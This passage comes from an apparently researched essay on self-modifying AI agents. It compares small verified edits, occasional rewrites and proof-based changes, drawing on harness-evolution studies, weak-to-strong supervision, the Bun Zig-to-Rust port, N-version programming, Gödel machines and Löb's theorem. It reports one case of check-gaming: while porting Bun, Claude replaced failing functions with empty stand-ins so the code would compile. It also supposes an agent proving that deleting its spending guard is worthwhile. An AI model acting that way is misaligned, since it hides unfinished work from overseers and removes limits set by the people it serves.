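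The accepted edits are easy to read. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, the loop kept three on a set of terminal tasks. They are instructions to create a first version of the required output early, to use the correct labels for images, and to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages. The agent's pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks, and pass rates rose on both sets of tasks in all nine combinations. The held-out gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the loop used those tasks to decide which edits to keep.

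The rule has two gaps as a safeguard for a particular behavior. First, it considers only how many tasks pass, so gains on shopping tasks can hide losses on approval tasks, as they can under a non-inferiority margin. Second, when several edits pass in the same round, the loop merges them into the next harness, which becomes the new baseline without having to pass the rule itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need stronger tests than checking that the pass rate does not fall.

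Small edits can also be too narrow. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that most edits made by one such process recorded fixes for particular failures rather than general strategies. The gains were marginal compared with simpler ways of using extra attempts at test time.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to safety instructions. The system changes one component, such as the safety prompt or the bank of written skills, and holds the rest of the harness fixed. It then runs the old and new harness on the same tasks in the same environments, so that differences in the tasks cannot explain a difference in the results. It accepts the change only if the new harness raises the average reward by a set amount without doing worse on safety, ordinary tasks or execution quality. It stores every accepted change with the evidence for it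 and the information needed to reverse it.

Mao and colleagues tested the evolved skills on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with its weights held fixed. On AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, the skills lowered the model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 56.45 to 16.80. Its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks also fell, from 83.09 to 77.46. The acceptance rule forbids losses on ordinary tasks, but it can detect them only on the tasks the system runs. When the researchers also trained the weights, the harmful score fell further to 12.27 and the harmless score to 71.31.

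In a related system, *SHE*, Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) split a safety harness into a system prompt, a bank of rules, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy for using tools. The system traces each failure to the part or parts responsible and edits only those. Over many rounds, this lowered the average success rate of attacks from 8.6% to 5.5%. The researchers then put the original version of one part at a time back into the finished harness. Attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time with the old rules, 7.0% with the old prompt, 7.3% with the old tool policy and 7.7% with the old memory, so the changes to each part had helped. Neither safety system was compared with one that makes the same improvements through large rewrites.

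### Aligning each model with the one before it

The same idea exists for systems whose behavior lies in their weights. People might be unable to supervise a model much more capable than they are, but they could align a slightly more capable one, use it to align the next, and so on. This is also an induction, with a new model at each step and alignment as the property to preserve.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of it with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

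recovered share = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When supervisors trained students directly, with no models in between, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but could recover over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

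Burns and colleagues then inserted two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, each trained on the answers of the one before. This bootstrapping clearly helped on chess, especially for the larger students, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. They found this unsurprising, because chess was the only one of the three where a larger gap between supervisor and student had made direct training less effective. The result is still discouraging for the alignment proposal, since predicting preferences is the task closest to alignment. They concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

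Later results are mixed. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), an intermediate model improved the final model's performance and reduced deception, defined here as behaving well in areas the supervisor knows about and badly in areas it does not. An intermediate supervisor knows more than the weakest one, which leaves fewer areas where this can happen. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain ending in GPT-4o mini and found that the intermediate step prevented some loss of accuracy, but the weak supervisor still did too much damage. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when the two models are closer in size, which supports the premise of bootstrapping but does not test a chain.

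Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains of models in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*. In their method, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each piece of text as the student writes it. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then passed its skill up through larger models to one with 14 billion. All eight chains did worse than having the smallest model teach the largest one in the chain directly. With the basic method, the 14-billion model reached 76.8% through the full chain and 77.7% directly, and the 7-billion model reached 70.0% to 71.3% through chains and 72.7% directly. The differences are small and concern mathematics, not alignment, but they are consistent, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

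A model can pass the check at its own step and still make the next step worse. In one of these chains, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.0% of the test problems, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5-billion model that had taught it, so a rule against falling scores would have accepted it. But the 3-billion model it then taught reached only 60.4%, while the same model reached 61.4% with the 0.5-billion model as its teacher. A chain depends on how well each model can teach the next, and the 1.5-billion model's test score did not measure that.

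## The case for occasional rewrites from a specification

Small changes keep nearly everything the previous version did, including workarounds whose purpose everyone has forgotten. Supporters of rewriting would rather keep the specification and regenerate the code from it whenever the code becomes too hard to understand.

In a 2025 talk, "The New Code", Sean Grove of OpenAI said that people who program with AI usually keep the generated code and throw away the prompts that express what they wanted. He compared this to shredding a program's source and carefully storing the compiled result. His main example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, anyone could check the document and see that this was a fault and not a design choice.

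Several companies released tools for specification-driven development that year. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit lead a programmer from written requirements to a design and a task list before an agent writes any code. Birgitta Böckeler, who reviewed such tools for Martin Fowler's website, found that they all start from a specification but often leave it unclear who maintains it afterwards. The startup Tessl was trying out specifications as the only thing people edit. When Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification, the results varied. Regenerating code therefore doesn't preserve behavior by itself, because the new code can differ from the old wherever the specification leaves a choice open.

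*The power of demolition*, an essay in favor of AI-assisted rewrites, describes a large product that had become a mess even though every decision behind it was sensible. Cautious refactoring took a lot of work and gained little, partly because the tests had decayed along with the code. The reasons for old decisions also get lost. Qoder, which makes a coding tool, observes that often only the people who were there remember why a strange workaround exists, so its developers store the specification and reasoning for every major change beside the code.

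Agents can build up such a mess faster than people. OpenAI describes a product for which agents wrote all the code, reaching about a million lines in five months through roughly 1,500 merged changes, with three engineers directing the work. The agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones, and the team spent its Fridays cleaning up. However, the team solved this by having agents make small cleanups continually, rather than by starting again.

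### One thorough check

Occasional rewrites let people concentrate their review effort on fewer changes. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent can spare 100 hours of expert review a year. If the agent adopts 400 small changes, each gets 15 minutes. If it makes two rewrites instead, each gets 50 hours, which is enough to replay a year of orders and try seriously to make the agent exceed its spending limit. Each small change also needs its own statistical evidence, which adds to the work.

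But a rewrite gives the reviewers more mistakes to find. If the 400 changes introduce eight faults and the quick reviews catch half, four remain. If the two rewrites introduce 60 faults, the long reviews have to catch more than 93% of them to leave fewer than four. These numbers are invented, but any argument for rewriting depends on the real fault counts and catch rates.

The other advantage is that the old version can serve as a reference. In differential testing, people run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so they don't need to know the right answers in advance. An agent that makes small changes can do this too, but if it compares each version only with the one before, any mistake it misses becomes part of the next reference. A team planning a rewrite is more likely to compare the new version with one that has been in use for years. Amazon used such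 a comparison, together with a proof, when it replaced the engine that authorizes requests to its cloud services.

### The Bun port

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. This comes close to self-modification, because the agent was replacing software it runs on, although an engineer directed the work.

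*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives memory bugs as a reason for the rewrite, since small fixes could not easily eliminate them. Zig leaves programmers to free memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because someone had freed it too early, twice or never. The team could have kept fixing these bugs one at a time, but Rust's compiler rejects many of them outright.

The old code served as the specification. Sumner asked for a translation so literal that anyone who understood the Zig would understand the Rust. He had the whole program translated at once because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to join the two languages. First, Claude and Sumner wrote a guide to translating common patterns and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.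 At the peak, about 64 instances worked at the same time.

The new code initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Told to get everything to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner then told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

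Sumner relied mainly on tests that existed before the port. The team had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port 11 days after starting, once every test passed on all six platforms. He also read much of the old and new code side by side.

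Nobody deleted or skipped an existing test, but the merge changed some. Jarred Sumner said in a Hacker News comment that it changed 28 test files. Some tests check that Bun reports an error on extremely nested input instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level and could handle the original 25,000 levels, so the nesting had to increase to 200,000 levels to trigger the error. A simple ban on editing tests would have blocked this legitimate change.

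By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved a line that added a file to a list and checked its position there. In simplified form:

```text
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Zig runs this line in every build, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from release builds, along with the call to `insert_stale` inside it. The feature worked for developers running debug builds and failed for some users.

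Other regressions involved behavior that nobody had thought to test. The new code crashed when a certain kind of text ended with a stray byte, which the old code had ignored. A placeholder left in the port lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Exceeding it also exposed an indexing mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. A translation judged by how closely it matches the old program will also preserve that program's mistakes.

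Claude Code switched to the new Bun on June 17, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. The rewrite also fixed faults. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use climbed to 6,745 MB, while the new version's leveled off at about 609 MB.

The stable release followed on August 20. It also contained many new features and, according to *Bun 1.4* by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), fixes for more than 2,900 issues. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that broke during a Japanese engineer's upgrade. For example, reading from a paused stream now returned one piece of data instead of everything waiting, so a program could silently process only part of a file. Any of the four might come from the translation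 or from a deliberate change made around the same time.

Critics also question what the port achieved. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) points to 13,365 blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules. Sumner puts about 4% of the Rust code in such blocks and expects the share to fall. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains of repeated delays, more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision), and the longest gap between stable releases since 2022. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that his team had long been horrified by the quality of Bun's Zig code. If he is right, a literal translation will have carried many of its flaws into Rust.

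### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub used its Copilot agent to help rewrite the agent's own harness, the Copilot runtime. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), the engineers' own account, describes moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks.

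GitHub's team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). It never had to switch all its users to an entirely new program at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests. The remaining TypeScript called the finished Rust parts through a connecting layer, the kind of temporary code Sumner had wanted to avoid. By late August, GitHub was shipping its command-line agent on the Rust runtime, with the terminal interface still in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

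Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes, but Jovanović stresses that no human read all of the Rust. The 800,000 lines were spread over 128 pull requests, an average of about 6,250 lines each, which is far more than most reviewers can read closely. Still, when something failed after a release, the most recently replaced components were the obvious place to look. GitHub rewrote the program in a series of fairly large steps, so its success supports gradual change at least as much as it supports rewriting. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team also moved its runtime from Python to Rust while the service was live, as Jaloza (2026) describes in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*.

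The teams behind Bun and GitHub's runtime both had old code to translate, so neither project is a pure example of regeneration from a specification. vinext, a reimplementation of the web framework Next.js, comes closer. One engineer directed an agent to build it in about a week for roughly $1,100, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*. It covered 94% of the original's programming interface and had more than 1,700 unit tests. The project depended on Next.js's thorough interface documentation, and few companies have anything comparable for their internal software. The 94% figure measures how much of the interface exists, not how faithfully each part behaves.

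### Requirements that exist only in the code

The classic objection to rewriting comes from Joel Spolsky's essay "Things You Should Never Do, Part I" (2000), which blamed Netscape's decline on the company's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch. Spolsky argued that old functions look messy because they have collected bug fixes. One odd-looking line might handle a computer that is short of memory, and another might handle a user who removes a disk while the program is reading it. Each bug may have taken weeks of use to find, and a programmer who starts again throws away all the fixes.

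*What's in a codebase?* similarly argues that the code is a product's most faithful specification, because it is what people actually use. Engineer's Codex is enthusiastic about rewrites by agents but agrees that they miss hidden behavior. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to port Bun by hand, while the agents' work cost about $165,000 at list prices. That answers part of Spolsky's case by removing much of the expense and delay, but it doesn't show which odd-looking lines matter. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI lets a few engineers modernize a system of several million lines in months.

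The purchasing agent's $500 limit shows how such a requirement can get lost. The English sentence that specifies it refers to spending for the day but does not name a time zone. The agent's server keeps time in UTC, the international standard, but the company is in New York. In winter, a new UTC day begins at 7 p.m. there. Early on, the agent spent nearly $500 just before seven one evening and nearly $500 again just after, and an engineer fixed the problem with one line of code:

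```python
def spending_day(moment):
    return moment.astimezone(ZoneInfo("America/New_York")).date()
```

The engineer never updated the specification. Years later, the agent regenerates the component from the English sentence and writes the obvious thing:

```python
def spending_day(moment):
    return moment.date()
```

Suppose the agent orders $400 of supplies at 6:30 on a January evening and another $300 at 7:30. The old version adds the two orders together and asks before placing the second, while the new version counts them on different days and places both without asking. The new code is a reasonable reading of the specification and may pass every test based on it.

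Differential testing can recover the lost rule, but only with suitable inputs. If the company replays a year of orders and all of them were placed between nine and five, the two versions will agree on every one. An automatic generator does better. Suppose it creates pairs of $300 orders at random times within a single winter day in New York. The versions disagree whenever one order falls before 7 p.m. and the other after it, which happens with probability

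2 × (19/24) × (5/24) ≈ 0.33.

About a third of the pairs therefore reveal the difference. A person still has to decide which version is right, and should then add the rule to the specification so that the next rewrite doesn't lose it. Programmers call this approach differential fuzzing when a program generates large numbers of inputs.

Andreas Kling, founder of the Ladybird browser project, applied the idea strictly when he used AI agents to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. Willison reports that Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output from the start, and that the port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running together to test them on ordinary websites. This part of the engine turns program text into instructions, so its output is easy to record and compare.

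Other behavior is harder to recover. A generator that creates small projects would probably never reach Bun's limit of 270,272 filenames. Replaying orders will not show what the purchasing agent does when a supplier's server fails halfway through a payment, unless someone simulates that failure. A rewrite meant to improve the agent will also produce many intended differences, and a reviewer can easily overlook a harmful change among them. Retraining from scratch is the counterpart of a rewrite for a trained model, and comparing the results is much harder.

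### Whether independent rewrites can check one another

If writing code is cheap, a company could have several agents each build a new version from the specification and compare the results. Engineers proposed this in the 1970s as N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the answer most versions give. The appeal is that if two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

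In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program took radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

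Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority of three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

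In a second paper, published in 1990, Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing two angles by comparing their cosines, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the values. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Having the programmers work separately had not prevented either kind of overlap.

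Language models are likely to have a similar problem, since many learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering questions is different from writing programs, but the result is a reason to doubt that using several models makes their errors independent. In the Bun port, the reviewers were instances of the same model as the programmer. They caught serious bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, but missed all 19 regressions.

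Versions built from the same specification also share its omissions. Two agents that regenerate the purchasing component might both use the server's date and lose the New York rule, and their versions would still agree on every order. Comparing either version with the old one could expose the mistake, because an engineer had already fixed it there.

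## The case for proving every change, and the logical obstacle to it

After any change, a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A fuzzer could run two versions of the purchasing agent's guard on a million orders and miss the one order on which they differ. The proof that the small edit to the guard changes nothing, by contrast, covers every order, including amounts the agent has never processed. But it assumes that the program counts in whole cents, and may fail for some amounts if the program stores dollars as rounded decimals.

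Some theorists would require a proof before every self-modification.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a full design for a system of this kind. The machine starts with two programs. One works on the machine's task, for example by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms, which its proofs may take for granted. These describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The code can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

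The searcher looks for a new program, which may rewrite any part of the machine, together with a proof that

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing to search.

Once it has both, the machine runs the new program. The test is the same for a one-line edit and a complete rewrite. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history, points out that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can pass.

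The right-hand side makes the test strict because continuing to search might turn up something better, so a mediocre improvement fails if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, then every switch the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. He also describes a looser version, closer to what someone trying to preserve behavior would want, which replaces > with ≥ so that the machine adopts a change as soon as it can prove the change will not make things worse.

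The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, if an edit doubles the speed of a subroutine that the searcher will use for years, the machine can show that the time saved exceeds the moment spent on the edit.

The Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people could not do much with such improvements either. That is hard to accept now that the Darwin Gödel Machine has more than doubled its score on SWE-bench through changes nobody had proved useful.

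Finding the proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, such a program would not run its first step for about 3,000 years. The search is still optimal in one technical sense, because this slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. A faster prover, such as a language model, could search instead, since the machine would still check every step of a proof before relying on it.

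In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, aim to approximate the original Gödel machine without its proofs. Their system judges how promising a coding agent is as a parent by the test scores of its descendants. This makes the search practical but loses the guarantee that the proofs provided.

Even with the guarantee, a Gödel machine preserves only what its utility function rewards. Suppose the purchasing agent's function counted money saved but left out the spending limit. The machine might then find a valid proof that deleting the guard raises utility. To protect the limit, the designers would have to write it into the utility function or also require a proof, for every change, that the limit still holds.

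### A billion modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in online discussions why he thought so strict a standard might be necessary. An AI system that improves itself far beyond human ability might make a billion changes on the way. If each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive N changes is

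(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

| Chance of failure per change | Survival after 1,000 changes | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 36.8% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.999999% | 99.999% | 99.0% |

A 99% chance of surviving a billion changes requires a failure chance of about 1 in 100 billion per change. Direct testing cannot establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require about 300 billion trials without a failure. Yudkowsky added that the trials would also have to match the situations the system will meet, which may be the harder condition.

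Proofs make failures in different changes depend on one another. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the axioms or the program that checks proofs. If both are correct, every change that passes has the property proved, however many changes there are. The total risk is then about 1%, not 1% per change. Yudkowsky thought such exact reasoning was possible because self-modification happens inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside. He did not claim that proofs would make a system completely safe.

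The participants in these discussions disputed the assumption that the chance of failure is independent and constant across changes, but none disputed the arithmetic. In 2013 one participant pointed out that the chance might shrink with each change. If it is 0.01 for the first change, 0.001 for the second, 0.0001 for the third and so on, the chance that any change ever fails is at most the sum, about 1.1%. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the chances have to shrink fast enough. If change number k fails with probability 0.01/k², the total never exceeds 1.7%. With 0.01/k, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 19% after a billion independent changes and keeps rising.

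Yudkowsky asked why the chances would shrink. He could imagine this happening if people or weaker AI systems solved many problems for the self-modifying system between changes, but he found that much outside help over such a long period implausible.

Failures can also depend on one another when the system doesn't use proofs, because a single flaw in the routine that approves changes will affect all of them. If there is a 5% chance that the routine has a flaw that would soon ruin the system, and the routine works perfectly without that flaw, the system has a 95% chance of surviving a billion changes. Early successes are evidence against a serious flaw, but ten good changes are little evidence against one that causes a failure once in a million changes.

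Others suggested that a later version might find and fix an early bug. The reply was that a bug in the part that judges changes may also cause the system to mislabel bugs, so there is no reason to expect it to return to its original goal. Both sides pictured a system working alone. If people keep the original specification and can still correct the system, repair is much more plausible.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that an AI system would need to prove its modifications safe, or be able to. People predict one another's behavior fairly well without proofs, and he thought statistical methods might also bound the risk over a long series of changes. He added that a system that does use proofs can choose modifications that are easy to analyze. For example, it might sort all possible situations into a few hundred groups and check that no path between the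 groups leads to overspending.

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, answered with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but ordinary human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realized how much confidence each change required and refused to make most of them. This is an intuition, not evidence, but it shows that their disagreement was about how reliable unproved reasoning can become.

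Bill Hibbard objected that proofs about the world rest on uncertain assumptions about the world. Suppose the purchasing agent proves that it will never spend more than $500 in a day without consent. The proof depends on assumptions about suppliers, such as that they charge the prices they quote. If the agent orders goods for $495 and the supplier adds $12 for shipping, the company has spent $507 even though every step of the proof was valid. This objection limits what a proof can guarantee, but it weakens the argument about a billion changes less. If the assumption about shipping is false, the first version is already unsafe, and further changes to the code don't make the assumption less accurate.

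### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own reasoning

Even if the axioms are right and the agent has all the time it needs, it still has difficulty when it tries to change the part of itself that does the reasoning.

People can study the first version of a system in detail, but as Fallenstein pointed out, they cannot do this for the millionth, which the version before it will design using principles nobody yet understands. They would instead like to rely on an argument that each version builds only safe successors. The first version faces the same problem, since it cannot foresee the millionth either. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Nate Soares and Fallenstein, compares a military drone with an AI acting as a general. Existing methods might prove that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general has to run a whole war and will devise strategies that nobody listed beforehand. If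 an agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

To see where the logic fails, let T be a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. T proves a statement if the rules lead from the axioms to that statement. Suppose the purchasing agent may take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It now wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it needs to establish the following:

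1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can prove the first line by analyzing the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. The agent cannot prove the second line, even though it looks like a formality because the agent relies on T for everything it does.

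The logical obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. For every statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. In other words, T can prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

Let S be "it is safe to send the company's whole balance to a stranger". If T proved the second line for every action, it would prove it for this one, and Löb's theorem would then give a proof that sending the money is safe. The same argument works for any other action, so a system that proves its own reliability in this general way would approve everything and be useless as a guard. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is separate from undecidability, the fact that no program can answer every question about what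 other programs will do.

Löb's proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which amounts to "if T proves L, then S". Kurt Gödel had shown how to build such sentences out of arithmetic. The proof starts from the assumption that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", because that is what L amounts to. T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Putting these together, T proves S.
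2. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combined with step 2, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then S".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can verify this proof, so it proves "T proves L". With step 3, it proves S.

The obstacle also arises outside self-modification. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved the statement that would permit the machine to act, the machine cannot act on the report. It has to get the whole proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of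 notes from a MIRI workshop, gives a more everyday example. An agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and finds the entry a week later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

### Trust that runs down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the obstacle in a 2013 paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". The word tiling, as the reference page *Tiling Agents* explains, refers to an agent that produces further agents like itself. The simplest solution in the paper uses the fact that a formal system can vouch for a weaker one. Designers can build a ladder of such systems:

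- T₀ has the basic axioms.
- T₁ has the axioms of T₀, plus "whatever T₀ proves is true".
- T₂ has the axioms of T₁, plus "whatever T₁ proves is true".

Higher levels of the ladder work the same way. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ includes the reliability of T₂ as an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. Each approval uses up one level, so the series stops at T₀.

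This favors rewrites over small steps, because a tiny speedup to the reasoner uses up one level, just as replacing it completely does. An agent with only three levels left should therefore combine its improvements into three thorough replacements.

The agent loses no levels when it changes other code, even if it makes a million such changes. For example, the proof that the new spending guard is equivalent to the old one requires no claim about what the agent will prove later.

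For this to work, the approval rule must require a proof only about the code that changed. If it requires a proof that the whole successor will always act safely, even an edit to a log message runs into the obstacle, because the successor contains a reasoner. Leaving the system unchanged runs into it too. *Vingean Reflection* calls this the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it keeps running.

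The ladder is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because designers can start a billion levels up. Every level follows the same pattern, so the description stays short, and if the axioms of T₀ are true, every level above it is reliable too. Dropping a level makes little difference to a purchasing agent, whose proofs about orders and ledgers would rarely need the higher levels. A billion approvals are therefore possible in principle, but an endless series is not. It is also strange for a self-improving system to become logically weaker with every generation, even as it becomes faster and more capable in other ways.

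### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for an infinite series of formal systems. In Herreshoff's construction, known as Marcello's waterfall, each system can prove the next trustworthy if a condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that none of the first n possible proofs in standard set theory yields a contradiction, where n is the system's place in the sequence. A computer can check this for any particular n, so each agent can approve its successor. But none of the systems can prove that the condition holds for every n, which keeps Löb's theorem from producing a contradiction.

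The waterfall has a different fault, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the purchasing agent must eventually report a billing error to a person, with no deadline. It reasons that it can leave the report to its successor, because the successor will put it off only after proving that someone will make it, and whatever the successor proves is true. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody makes the report. In *Vingean Reflection*, a variant called the consistency waterfall avoids this. But in both versions the agent has to modify itself at every step, because it can trust the next system in the sequence but not the one it is using, and this is a bad property in an agent whose owners want it to stay the same.

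Another construction, model polymorphism, lets the agent prove that its actions are safe without specifying the number of remaining levels. This avoids both the procrastination paradox and the need for constant self-modification, but the agent loses some of its trust in itself. It can trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. If it sees a copy in an identical situation prove that an action is safe and take it, the agent still has to prove for itself that the action is safe.

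Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their implementation lets a user infer S from "HOL4's logic proves S" by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists, which HOL4's own axioms cannot prove. Extending the method to model polymorphism requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, so the ladder returns as a series of ever larger sets. Their 2015 paper is one of the three reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

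Weaver changed what the agent has to conclude. The easiest repair for his machine and its assistant is a new rule under which a proof that T proves A permits any action that a proof of A would permit. This rule also solves the notebook problem. But the machine might prove only "either A is true or T proves A". A proof of either half would permit the action, but the machine has proved neither, so it cannot act.

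Weaver therefore introduced the notion of an assertible statement, meaning one for which there is a perfect justification. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its consistency is assertible. Weaver also showed that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. Designers who accept this result could let an agent act on assertible statements.

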